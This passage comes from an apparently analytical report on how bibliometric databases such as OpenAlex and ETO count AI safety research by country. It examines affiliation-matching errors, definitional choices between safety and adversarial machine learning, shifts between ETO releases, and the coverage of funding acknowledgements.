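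These failures probably lower the American and British totals more than those of other countries, since many of the field's nonprofits are in those two countries. The effect on the American total is probably small, because universities and large companies produce most of the papers. It could matter more for Britain, whose total is much smaller and very close to Germany's.

### Which errors disappear in a country's total

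Mix-ups between institutions in the same country, like most of those at École des Ponts, do not change the country's total, but wrongly adding a foreign institution does. Suppose the software wrongly adds an Israeli affiliation to the imaginary paper with four American authors, one Chinese author and one French author. Under whole counting, Israel gains a full paper and no other country loses anything. Under fractional counting, Israel would gain only part of the paper, but another country would lose that part. Extra affiliations therefore distort country totals more under whole counting, especially for countries with few papers of their own.

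Errors in opposite directions only partly cancel out. Suppose the true totals are those in ETO's table, 11,829 American papers and 6,772 Chinese ones, and each paper comes from a single country. If software mislabels 5% of each country's papers as the other's, the United States loses 591 papers and gains 339, so its total falls to 11,576 and China's rises to 7,025. The American lead falls from 75% to 65%. Equal error rates understate the leading country's lead, but they can't reverse the order unless the software mislabels more than half of the papers.

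Wrong matches are very unlikely to explain the American lead. The errors would have to go mostly in one direction, with about 2,500 of the papers labelled American (21%) actually being Chinese. École des Ponts had a similar error rate, but most of those mistakes stayed within France. The watch-list check found confusion between countries in only about 0.25% of strings, and even a rate many times higher would be very unlikely to account for the lead.

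The United Kingdom's position is much less secure. The country would overtake Germany if 118 British papers were missing from its total, or if 59 of the papers counted for Germany were really British. Errors affecting about 2% to 5% of either country's papers would be enough to reverse their order.

### Repairing the records

How to fix an error depends on where it is. If OpenAlex has linked an affiliation to the wrong institution, a paying member can correct its own links in bulk. Anyone else can report a single paper, as OpenAlex's *Affiliations* explains. If the institution's entry has the wrong name or parent organisation, the correction has to go through ROR, and OpenAlex then copies it. A nonprofit with no entry can ask ROR to add one, which is probably the most useful step it can take to get its papers counted.

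OpenAlex once took corrections from a much wider group through Works-magnet, a tool run by France's research ministry. Borrego and Urbano found that requests arrived much faster than OpenAlex could handle them. By the end of November 2025, users had submitted 106,087 requests, and 54,667 of them were still open, more than twice as many as three months earlier. OpenAlex later processed the remaining requests, applied about 165,000 corrections from the tool, and stopped accepting corrections through it. OpenAlex says it limits the new editor to members because it doesn't have the resources to check requests from everyone.

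This work improves some countries' records more than others. A ministry organised the French institutions, but a nonprofit with five researchers may not know that its papers are missing. The editor also can't supply missing affiliation text, so many preprints need another source, such as the open arXiv file from COMET.

Corrections in one database don't always reach others. ETO does its own matching, so correcting a link in OpenAlex won't change ETO's tables. Adding missing text to OpenAlex or a new entry to ROR can help both OpenAlex and ETO.

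Researchers who compare countries don't have to wait for these repairs. OpenAlex has a searchable list of raw strings, showing how many works use each one and which institutions and countries its software assigned. Researchers could search it for every known AI safety organisation and correct the obvious mistakes before counting, much as Cottier and colleagues did for OpenAI. Correcting only the familiar names would introduce a new bias, so they would need to check Chinese organisations and foreign branches as carefully as American ones.

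## Does the ranking depend on what counts as safety research?

ETO's *AI safety* page ranks the United States first for 2019 to 2024, while its *Adversarial machine learning* page ranks China first for the same years. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models and defences against them. ETO uses the same corpus, matching software and counting rule for both tables, so the order changes with the topic even though the affiliation data are the same.

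| | AI safety | Adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 (21%) | 6,064 (18%) |
| China | 6,772 (12%) | 8,984 (27%) |
| Germany | 2,588 (5%) | 905 (3%) |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 (4%) | 1,405 (4%) |
| India | 2,327 (4%) | 3,848 (12%) |
| United States, most cited tenth | 1,643 (30%) | 854 (26%) |
| China, most cited tenth | 916 (16%) | 1,084 (32%) |

The last two rows cover only the most-cited 10% of papers in each year. Other countries also change places. Germany has 117 more papers than the United Kingdom in AI safety but 500 fewer in adversarial machine learning.

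Companies follow the same pattern. Microsoft has 326 papers in the safety table and 140 in the adversarial one, and Amazon has 194 and 50. Tencent has 162 and 128, and Alibaba has 125 in each. Chinese researchers in both companies and universities seem to concentrate much more on attacks and defences.

ETO's definition of AI safety includes adversarial attacks, but China has 2,212 more papers in the adversarial table than in the safety table. At least that many Chinese papers on adversarial machine learning therefore don't count as AI safety, partly because of how ETO sorts papers.

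### How ETO decides what is safety research

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, monitoring, and testing systems where they are used. It leaves out most work on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and the use of AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as detecting network intruders. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify, as are papers that rely on better benchmark scores to show their value. Excluding the latter could leave out a good deal of research on defending image classifiers.

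ETO says the definition is "broad by design", because it wanted to cover many plausible views of the field. Someone concerned mainly with the long-term risks of advanced AI may have a much smaller body of work in mind.

According to ETO's documentation, staff applied the definition to the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. That isn't very high for a yes-or-no decision, because two people guessing at random would agree on 50% if half the papers were about safety. In that case, 75% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.5.

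ETO then wrote 83 labelling rules. Sixty-nine look for particular words, venues or years, and the other 14 use groups of papers with similar wording. ETO used the rules to give rough labels to the hand-labelled papers and 15,000 others, then trained a classifier on those labelled papers. It ran the classifier on all English-language AI papers in its corpus.

In ETO's test, ETO's staff labeled 73.1% of the papers the classifier selected as AI safety research (its precision). The classifier selected 79.8% of all the papers the staff labeled as safety research (its recall). Another reader would reject about a quarter of the staff's labels.

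Precision could be lower in the full corpus. ETO took some of its test papers from safety conferences and workshops, but only about 2% of AI research is about safety, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. When safety papers are that rare, even a small error rate on the other papers produces many false matches.

ETO has no such classifier for adversarial machine learning. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes the method ETO uses for narrower topics. Software converts a topic's Wikipedia page and the page's references into a list of numbers, does the same for each paper's title and abstract, and measures how similar the two lists are. A paper usually counts towards its three highest-scoring topics, which ETO calls "a liberal standard". Aiken and colleagues warn that a high rank in one field doesn't imply the same relevance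 as a high rank in another.

The two tables therefore differ in method as well as subject, and the classifier's average recall can't explain the gap between them. If all 8,984 Chinese papers in the adversarial table met ETO's definition of AI safety, a classifier with 79.8% recall would have found about 7,170 of them. The safety table has only 6,772 Chinese papers on all subjects combined. Either the classifier misses Chinese papers on attacks unusually often, or many papers in the adversarial table aren't safety research by ETO's definition, or both. The State Grid Corporation of China is among the ten companies with the most adversarial papers, and its 36 papers may be more about protecting power networks than AI models.

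### Errors that differ by country

A classifier can make many mistakes without distorting national shares, as long as it makes them equally often for every country. The true number of safety papers is:

**true number = number selected × precision ÷ recall**

Multiplying by precision removes the papers that don't belong, and dividing by recall adds back the ones the classifier missed. Of the roughly 56,000 papers in ETO's table, about 41,000 would be real safety papers, and the classifier would have missed another 10,000. The table's total would be about 9% too high, but if precision and recall are the same for every country, each country's share is right.

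ETO gives only overall rates. With different rates for each country, the picture could change considerably, as this invented example shows:

| | Papers in ETO's table | Assumed precision | Assumed recall | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 70% | 85% | 9,742 |
| China | 6,772 | 80% | 65% | 8,335 |

The American lead falls from 75% to 17%. For differences in recall alone to explain the 75% lead, a classifier that finds 80% of American safety papers would have to find only 46% of Chinese ones.

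A gap that large is unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible because most of the labelling rules depend on wording. A Chinese team might describe its work as making a model "secure" where an American team would write "safe". A rule based on the word "safe" would count only the American paper, even if both teams did the same experiment.

Checking precision by country would be easy. If someone read 300 of the selected papers from each country, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Recall is much harder to check, because 300 real safety papers might be spread among 15,000 AI papers. A language model could do the first screening, and people could read the uncertain cases.

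### Where others draw the line

Before ETO had its classifier, Toner and Acharya (2022), of its parent organisation CSET, looked for AI safety research in groups of papers that cite one another. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, they began with a keyword search that found 42 groups. They then read titles and abstracts to discard the irrelevant groups and kept eight, with 15,197 papers in total.

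| Area | Papers | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | United States first, China growing fast |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | United States first, EU a close second |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | United States first, EU second, China third |

Reward learning means having a model infer what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal. Toner and Acharya found it an awkward fit for safety research, since much of the work aims only to make robots more responsive to their users. They estimate in one place that 81% of one group of reward-learning papers are relevant to safety, and in another that 56% are.

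Most of the robustness papers are about adversarial examples, and the United States was still clearly ahead in 2020. This doesn't necessarily conflict with ETO's newer table, because China's lead seems to be recent. Between 2019 and 2024, China's yearly output in adversarial machine learning grew by 105%, while American output fell by 9%. If both changed at a steady pace, the United States published about 1,060 papers to China's 980 in 2019, and about 960 to China's 2,010 in 2024.

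China's strength in this area is also visible in a sample with hand-recorded affiliations. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, studied 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published from 2019 to 2024. They searched the ACL Anthology for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", then recorded the institutions from each paper themselves. Most of the research came from institutions in Asia.

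Missing metadata can't explain that result. The result doesn't show how much of the work is Chinese, because Lent and colleagues report continents, and Asia includes India, South Korea and Singapore. The sample is small, but it covers about a third of the papers on the subject at the main language-technology conferences. The sample leaves out preprints, where many papers on attacks first appear. English is one of the languages studied in 97% of the papers, so a count of English-language research can include this work.

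OpenAlex has a topic called "Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning". A ranking that uses this topic as a proxy for AI safety research would probably resemble ETO's adversarial table more than its safety table.

Two definitions can also produce similar totals from different sets of papers. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a search for "trustworthy AI" that used terms from an American government framework for managing AI risk. The search led to 18 groups with 29,858 papers over five years, and ETO's AI safety total at the time was about 30,000. The two sets overlap, but privacy is one of the main subjects of the trustworthy AI papers, and ETO's safety definition mostly excludes it.

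*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how little safety research deals with harm to Black communities, uses the narrowest recent definition of safety research. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted only work on highly capable systems as safety, including work on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They put the robustness of narrower or already deployed models in a separate class, and discrimination and privacy under ethics.

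This left 2,182 safety papers, of which only 127 (6%) were mainly about adversarial robustness. Another 422 were about red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The ethics class has 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination. ETO would count many of those as safety research, which could increase the safety total by up to 81%.

Silva and Oduro compared these labels with an earlier classification, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which covers 12 conferences over the same years. The two sets of labels matched closely on which papers were about ethics, but the earlier safety category was broader because it included robustness and explainability. Neither study ranks countries, but whether robustness counts as safety research would probably affect China's share more than America's.

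### One Chinese word for safety and security

The usual Chinese term for AI safety is 人工智能安全 (*réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*). Its last word, *ānquán*, means both safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* points out. A Chinese paper on 人工智能安全 may therefore be about a model pursuing the wrong goals or about hackers stealing its data.

Translators from Chinese have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the same word. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "security", but the section on security begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and then turns to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, whose worries about AI most English speakers would call safety concerns. The English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, has "safety" in its title, but its first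 principle calls for "comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security".

The Chinese term 人工智能安全 can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security", which can bias a count in either direction. Searching a Chinese database for this term and an English one for "AI safety" will collect cybersecurity papers from China but not from the United States. Concordia AI avoids this problem by excluding security topics by hand. Searching English abstracts for "AI safety", however, undercounts China because it misses Chinese papers whose authors translated the term as "AI security".

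Toner and Acharya repeated some of their searches with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no further groups of papers. That is mildly reassuring, but their keywords were mostly technical phrases such as "adversarial example", which are much less ambiguous than *ānquán*. The distinction between safety and security is shifting in English too, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

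### The case for a broad definition and the case for a narrow one

A broad definition includes work that protects people from systems already in use. For example, small stickers on a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. Research that prevents this could save lives, whether or not anyone builds a superhuman AI.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for this view from a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. The papers covered eight kinds of risk, including adversarial attacks. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and think that linking it too closely to human extinction drives away researchers who work on safety for other reasons.

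Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because their database search returned only papers containing a word that begins with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a search for "robust" will naturally find robustness research. However, they kept only papers whose stated motivation included the need for safe AI.

The main argument for a narrow definition is that a broad total can hide how little work exists on a particular danger. Silva and Oduro's collection has only 28 papers on AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk combined. A government that wants to know who is studying how to keep advanced AI under control would learn almost nothing from ETO's total of 56,000 papers. Silva and Oduro also chose the narrow definition because it resembles the one in AI companies' safety frameworks, and those frameworks determine which risks a company acts on.

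Narrow definitions have their own geographical bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later collection, for example, drew on organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. A definition based on what such groups study will tend to favour the countries where those groups are based.

A third option is to separate safety from security by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, reserve "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. In their analogy, a checksum catches accidental errors in a message, but someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum, so stopping them takes cryptography with a secret key.

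Under this rule, nearly all adversarial machine learning counts as security. So do most attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, which would remove up to a quarter of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Lin and colleagues admit that safety and security overlap in practice, since a hacker who takes over a self-driving car can make it crash. The distinction is useful for choosing defences, but it would be odd to tell a policymaker that research on preventing such a crash isn't safety research.

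The best way to compare countries is to publish results for each part of safety research separately. A single total depends mainly on how much of each part someone chose to include. Adversarial robustness needs its own row because its country ranking is so different.

### When the definition matters more than the metadata

ETO's tables don't show how many papers count as both safety and adversarial research. But if we assume that the same share of each country's adversarial papers is already in the safety table, we can estimate how much the American lead would change after removing those papers or adding all the missing ones.

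| Share of adversarial papers already in the safety table | American papers per Chinese paper, without adversarial work | American papers per Chinese paper, with all adversarial work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 1.3 |

The current ratio of the United States to China is 1.75. Removing adversarial work could more than double it, bringing it close to the ratio of more than four to one that Azmi and colleagues found by searching Scopus for "AI safety". Including all adversarial work would leave the United States only slightly ahead. China would lead the combined field only if the safety table already included a much smaller share of Chinese adversarial papers than of American ones, which is possible if the classifier often misses Chinese papers on attacks.

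The definition therefore affects the comparison between the United States and China more than missing affiliations do. The ratio of American to Chinese papers falls from 1.75 to 0.67 between ETO's two tables. Missing country labels could cause a change that large only if the database labelled Chinese papers less than 39% as often as American ones. The rough corrections based on papers about language models reduced the ratio only to about 1.3 or 1.4.

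Metadata errors matter more once the definition is fixed and the countries have similar paper counts, as Germany and the United Kingdom do in AI safety. The United Kingdom leads Germany by 500 papers in adversarial machine learning, so an error just large enough to reverse their order in AI safety would not change their order there.

A narrower definition also makes good metadata more important, because it leaves fewer papers and a larger share of them come from small nonprofits and company websites, which databases handle badly. In Silva and Oduro's set of 28 papers on the most severe risks, assigning three to the wrong country would shift that country's share by 11 percentage points.

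## Why the measured American share fell from 40 to 21 percent

ETO has released its AI safety figures three times, moving the period forward by a year each time. The American share fell from 40% to 30% and then to 21%, while the Chinese share stayed at 12%. The number of American papers hardly changed, so the falling share does not reflect a collapse in American research.

The first figures come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), the second from its *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025), and the third from its current *AI safety* page.

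| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety papers | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| American share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| American papers | about 12,000 | about 13,500 | 11,829 |
| Chinese papers | about 3,600 | about 5,400 | 6,772 |
| American share of the most cited tenth | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of the most cited tenth | 20% | 18% | 16% |

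For the first two periods, ETO gives totals and shares, so each country's count is the total multiplied by its share. For the third, ETO gives country counts and shares, so the total is a country's count divided by its share.

### Did American researchers publish less?

Each period covers six years and overlaps the next by five. Between the second and third releases, ETO dropped 2018 and added 2024. With the same counting method in both releases, the American total could have fallen by 1,700 only if Americans had published 1,700 fewer safety papers in 2024 than in 2018.

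ETO's own table makes this very unlikely, since it shows American output growing by 66% from 2019 to 2024. If growth was steady, the US produced about 1,500 papers in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024. Output would then have to have been about 4,200 in 2018 and fallen by almost two thirds in one year.

Rounding doesn't explain the drop either. Even if "about 45,000" meant as few as 42,500 papers and the American share was 29.5%, the second release would still have had about 12,500 American papers, 700 more than the third.

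ETO must therefore be finding fewer American papers for the same years than it used to. The same growth rates can be used to estimate what the current method would have found in the earlier periods:

| | Count implied by the original release | Estimate from the current table |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017–2022 | 12,000 | 9,700 |
| United States, 2018–2023 | 13,500 | 10,700 |
| China, 2017–2022 | 3,600 | 3,700 |
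| China, 2018–2023 | 5,400 | 5,000 |

The Chinese estimates are close to the original figures, but the American estimates are about 20% lower. Both assume steady growth since 2017, which is probably not quite right. A safer minimum is that 12% of American papers from 2018–2023 were lost, which assumes only that Americans published no more safety papers in 2018 than in 2024.

### How much is growth in other countries?

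Some of the fall in the American share is probably real, because output grew faster in every other country in ETO's top ten than in the United States. French output grew by 109%, British by 119%, German by 139%, Chinese by 365% and Indian by 1,481%.

If both countries' output grew at a steady pace, China would have gone from about 460 papers in 2019 to 2,130 in 2024. The United States would have had more than three times as many papers as China in 2019 but only about 18% more in 2024, well below its 75% lead for the whole period. These yearly figures are rough, and some of the growth could come from better labelling of recent papers.

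Growth elsewhere accounts for an estimated three points of the latest drop, from 30% to 21%, and the change in measurement for the other six. This assumes the old method would have kept finding about a quarter more American papers than the new one. It would then have found about 14,900 for 2019–2024, or 27% of the 56,000 papers worldwide. The split is approximate because ETO may also have remeasured the world total.

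The earlier drop, from 40% to 30%, is different because the American count rose by 12%, roughly in line with the current growth rate, while the world total rose by half. If ETO's method didn't change, the world must have published at least 15,000 safety papers in 2023 alone. ETO did report an especially big jump that year. It also keeps adding papers to earlier years as its sources supply them, which could account for some of the increase.

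### Papers with no country

ETO's totals include papers with no recorded country, according to its documentation. A growing number of these papers would lower the American share even if the American count stayed the same.

This probably contributed to the first drop. Of the 15,000 papers added to the total, about 1,500 are from the United States, 1,800 from China and 2,400 from Europe. The remaining 9,300 or so must come from other countries or have no country listed, though joint papers make this figure inexact.

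India, Canada, Australia and Japan are the four largest countries outside those three groups in ETO's current table, and together they have only about 5,900 papers for 2019–2024. Smaller producers such as Singapore and South Korea would add more, but it is hard to reach 9,300 extra papers unless many papers have no country.

Unlabelled papers can't explain the whole fall from 40% to 21%. If every country had lost the same proportion of its labels, the Chinese share would have fallen from 12% to about 6%. Instead it stayed level, and the ratio of American to Chinese papers fell from 3.3 to 1.75. Either Chinese output grew faster than American output, or American papers lost their labels more often. The growth figures support the first explanation, and the missing American papers in the third release are consistent with the second.

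The American share of the most cited papers fell by 48% between the first and third releases, compared with 47% for all papers. The loss therefore isn't limited to obscure papers with poor records.

Delays in the data are a weaker explanation. ETO warns that its figures for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, but the data in each release ended about two years before ETO published it, so the delay should have affected all three releases about equally.

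### What ETO changed in October 2025

According to ETO's change log for the Merged Academic Corpus, ETO updated its matching of organisations, its classification of research fields and its underlying data sources on 16 October 2025, between the second and third releases. The log has only one entry between the first two releases, from December 2024, when ETO added new subjects. The log covers only major changes, so smaller ones could be missing.

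ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains the October changes. Until then, ETO had taken most of its affiliation data in cleaned form from its sources. Its own matching software added more than 3.5 million links to countries and 3 million to organisations. ETO also warned that "some publication counts have gone down" because it had corrected countries and affiliations.

The announcement doesn't mention AI safety or which countries' counts fell. Still, the American figures show such a fall, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) confirms that the third release uses the corrected affiliations.

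ETO also removed Web of Science, which shrank the corpus by about 7%. It found that the loss was fairly uniform across regions and fields, in which case it shouldn't have changed any country's share by much. The 7% loss is also smaller than the American one, which was at least 12%.

One problem with the matching update as an explanation is that the American count rose for AI research in general. If the new software simply recognised fewer American organisations, that count should have fallen. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million papers for 2017–2022, 18% of them American, or about 216,000. In ETO's current figures for all AI research, the United States has 261,681 papers for 2019–2024, or 14%. Its share fell by about a fifth, compared with almost half in AI safety.

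American growth rates don't explain this difference. In the current tables, American AI safety output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024 and American AI output by 35%, so safety should have become a larger part of American AI research. But its share of American AI papers fell from 5.6% in the first release to 4.5% in the third. Whatever ETO changed seems to have reduced the American count much more in safety than in the rest of AI.

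The new matching may have corrected mistaken American labels that were unusually common on safety papers. The set of safety papers may also have changed, because ETO chooses them with a classifier that makes a fair number of mistakes. If a new version selected more papers from other countries and fewer American ones, the American share would fall even if every affiliation were correct.

ETO doesn't report any change to the safety classifier. The new classification of research fields shouldn't matter, since ETO uses separate models to identify AI and safety papers. A paper must pass ETO's general AI classifier before it can count as safety research. ETO has replaced the language model behind that classifier, but doesn't give a date for the change in its log.

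The October update is the most likely cause of the missing American papers, because its timing fits the drop and ETO says it lowered some counts. The evidence that the measurement changed is much stronger than the evidence that any particular part of the update was responsible.

### Google's fall to seventh place

The organisation rankings also changed more than one new year of papers should cause, given that the other five years are the same. In the second release, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford were the three biggest producers. In the third, Google fell to seventh with 363 papers, behind four American universities, including MIT and Berkeley.

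A change in how papers are matched to organizations is more likely to explain Google's drop than a bad year at the company. ETO doesn't group a company's branches under the parent, so some papers that once counted for Google may now be listed under another name. That would lower Google's rank without changing the American total, unless the other name belonged to a foreign branch.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, by contrast, rose from outside the top ten in the second release to third place in the next, with 494 papers. Tsinghua University, the only institution outside the United States in the second release's top ten, rose from fifth to second, and the Technical University of Munich entered at ninth. China's rapid growth could explain some of the Academy's rise, but such a large jump in one year suggests that the matching also contributed.

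Germany also overtook the United Kingdom in the third release. If many papers from Google's London researchers had moved from the American total to the British one, the United Kingdom should have gained ground, but there is no sign that it did.

### The same problem in other databases

In its methodological note *OpenAlex*, the OECD warns that its publication data for 2024 show a drop caused by changes in how OpenAlex processed data and by outside factors that affected what was available. It describes these as mostly one-time shifts or temporary breaks. The causes it lists include new data sources, inaccurate metadata and different ways of classifying documents.

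A reader who saw only the OECD's chart might think that researchers published less in 2024. ETO's readers could make a similar mistake about the United States, and ETO's page has no warning about it.

OpenAlex is one of ETO's sources, so its errors may also have affected ETO's figures directly. The loss of affiliations that Jahn found came after OpenAlex moved to a new system in November 2025, a few months before ETO's third release. ETO normally takes in new data every week, so some of the loss could have carried over into its tables. The loss is unlikely to be the main cause, since it should also have lowered the American count for AI in general. If it did have an effect, OpenAlex's later repairs haven't corrected it, because ETO's safety table had the same figures in November 2026 as in March.

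### What would settle it

ETO has never said why the American share fell so far. In its second release, it said only that American authors dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones, and that the difference may not be meaningful. But in the published figures, the American lead over Europe shrank much more, from 21 points to 12 among all papers and from 43 to 27 among the most cited. ETO may have compared the new figures with a recalculated version of the old ones, but it doesn't say so.

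ETO could settle most of the question by publishing two sets of numbers. The first is the American and Chinese counts for every year since 2017, recalculated with the current method. An American total of about 10,700 papers for 2018–2023 would confirm the remeasurement explanation. The second is the number of safety papers with no country in each year, which would show their share of the total and whether they are increasing.

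ETO announced the corrected data for the Research Almanac in 2025 but did not move the period forward to 2019–2024 until 2026. For several months, its safety page probably showed 2018–2023 with the new matching. If a saved copy of the page shows that version, comparing it with the second release would separate the effect of the update from the effect of changing the years.

Outsiders can also run some tests with ETO's public files. The *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* dataset gives the number of joint AI safety papers for each pair of countries in each year, leaving out any pair with fewer than 25. ETO first released it in December 2024, before the matching update. If a later version has a different number of American–Chinese papers for 2021, new research can't explain the change, but late additions to the database could.

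The December 2024 version of *Country AI Activity Metrics* allows a similar check on each country's AI papers. It covers AI as a whole and some subfields, so it could show whether the update lowered American counts outside safety.

Anyone can also count the safety papers that have no country, at least in OpenAlex. *CSET scholarly literature metadata over OpenAlex works*, a public file from ETO's parent organisation, includes the safety classifier's results for AI papers in English, and combining it with OpenAlex would give a count for each year. The result wouldn't match ETO's table exactly, because ETO also uses other sources and its own matching software. But it would use one set of safety labels for every year, so a change in the classifier couldn't affect the trend.

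## Can funding acknowledgements show who pays for the research?

An affiliation shows where a researcher works, but not who pays for the work. If an American foundation funds a project at Oxford, the paper is counted only as British when papers are sorted by affiliation. To find out which countries pay for research, analysts therefore use funding acknowledgements, where authors name their grants and sponsors.

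An acknowledgement is good evidence that a funder supported a particular paper, but a poor guide to what a country spends on AI safety. Databases miss many acknowledgements, and much of the field's funding is never acknowledged in a paper.

### From the printed statement to a funder's country

Suppose the acknowledgements in the imaginary six-author paper list the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) and Google as funders. To record this, a database has to obtain the statement, pick out the three names, match each to a known organisation and look up its country. Even then, the database may not show which of the six authors received which money, because many acknowledgements omit this.

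Publishers can include funders' names in the records they send to Crossref, but many do so for only some papers or none. In *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, Kramer and de Jonge (2026) return to 5,004 papers they first studied in 2022, all from research funded by the Dutch Research Council. Crossref had some funding information for 67% of the papers, the council's name for 53% and its correct identifier for 45%, so a search by identifier would have missed more than half of them.

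Databases can also take funders' names from the paper itself. Web of Science and Scopus do this, as does Dimensions, a commercial database that also collects grant records. OpenAlex relied on Crossref until it started searching full texts for funders, a change it announced in January 2026.

The funder names then need matching, which is difficult for much the same reasons as matching affiliations. In *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026) collected 7.4 million distinct funder names from Web of Science and matched 1.9 million, which account for 72% of funder mentions. They failed to match only three of the 2,901 names that occur at least 1,000 times, but 74% of the rarest names. Specialist funders of AI safety are mostly small and new, so their names are more likely to be rare.

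One of the software's matching rules could attribute a Chinese grant to an American funder. If a funder's name begins with the name of a known organisation, and that part makes up at least half of the text, the software can match the two. "National Science Foundation of China" begins with the full name of the American foundation, which makes up three quarters of the text. The software checks exact names and known alternatives first, so it should match the usual forms of the Chinese name correctly, but it might match an unusual variant to the American foundation.

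Some names fit several organisations. Many countries have a "Ministry of Education", for example. Dalsgaard and colleagues suggest choosing the one in the same country as the first author or, failing that, the last, second or third author, in that order. This is sensible, but the funder's country then sometimes comes from the affiliations, so it can't be treated as separate evidence. A missing affiliation can also lead an analyst to the wrong funder, as well as leaving a country missing.

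### How much the databases capture

*Coverage and Quality of OpenAlex Funding Data* (Sorgatz and Schniedermann, 2025) provides the most useful baseline. It compares funding data for 28.6 million publications from 2010 onwards that appear in OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science, using 2024 copies of all three. Among publications with funding data in at least one database, only 40% had any in OpenAlex. The two commercial databases, Scopus and Web of Science, had far more, although each lacked some that the other had.

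OpenAlex's coverage rose steadily for publications from 2013 to 2021, levelled off at around 55%, then fell for those from 2022, while the commercial indexes improved. A chart of funded research based on OpenAlex would therefore have shown growth partly due to better records, then a decline that probably didn't happen.

For publications with a German affiliation, the OpenAlex figure was 39%, about the same as for the world, but it varied a good deal between German funders. About 10% of papers funded by the German Research Foundation had funding data only in a commercial index, compared with 25% of those funded by the German Academic Exchange Service. A country that pays for research through one large, well-known agency will probably appear to fund more research than one that uses many smaller agencies.

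The commercial indexes aren't a reliable standard either. Web of Science and Scopus listed the same number of funders for fewer than half of the publications that Sorgatz and Schniedermann compared.

OpenAlex has improved a great deal since then. In September 2025 it began a three-year project with $3.6 million from Wellcome, a British charitable foundation. By January 2026, it had added millions of links between funders and papers by searching full texts, and had imported records of 11.5 million grants directly from funders. It also gave each grant its own record, with separate links to funders and papers. This structure replaced the older "grants" field, so funding counts from before and after the change aren't comparable.

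Kramer and de Jonge tested the new data with their Dutch papers in February 2026. Kramer added OpenAIRE, the European open database, in *Open funding metadata* (2026).

| Database | Dutch-funded papers with any funding data |
|---|---|
| Web of Science | 83% |
| Dimensions | 81% |
| Scopus | 78% |
| OpenAlex | 78% |
| Crossref | 67% |
| OpenAIRE | 61% |

The Dutch council funded the research behind all 5,004 papers, so every figure should be 100%. The figures for the commercial databases seem to date from the 2022 study, and those databases may have improved since then too. The results also cover only one funder, in a rich country. They show only whether a paper has any funding data, and that data may name a different funder.

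Dalsgaard and colleagues checked whether the databases had the right funders by reading the acknowledgements in 250 papers from Web of Science and 100 each from OpenAlex and Dimensions. Their OpenAlex data are from September 2025, before the full-text search.

| | Share of real funders found | Share of listed funders that were right | Papers with every funder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 73% | 96% | 54% |
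| OpenAlex | 64% | 95% | 42% |
| Dimensions | 60% | 86% | 48% |

The funders that OpenAlex and Web of Science list are nearly always correct, but both databases miss many others. The check on OpenAlex and Dimensions covered only papers with at least one recorded funder, so including papers with no funding data would make the gaps larger.

### Whose money goes unrecorded

As with missing affiliations, these gaps distort a comparison only if they affect some countries more than others. Countries differ in how often researchers name their grants. If researchers name the grant in 95% of the papers one government funds and 70% of the papers another funds, the first government appears to fund 36% more papers, even if both fund the same number.

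Salaries cause a similar problem. A professor funded by competitive grants will probably name them, but one whose university pays for everything out of its general government budget may have nothing to acknowledge, even though taxpayers covered the whole cost.

For China, the main question is how reliably researchers name the NSFC, a major state funder of basic research. Dalsgaard and colleagues don't give a figure for this, but their maps show that Web of Science and Dimensions record funding for a relatively high share of papers from China, as they do for North America and Europe. OpenAlex records less overall. Chinese funding is not obviously missing from the commercial indexes, but the maps don't distinguish how often researchers have grants from how often they mention them.

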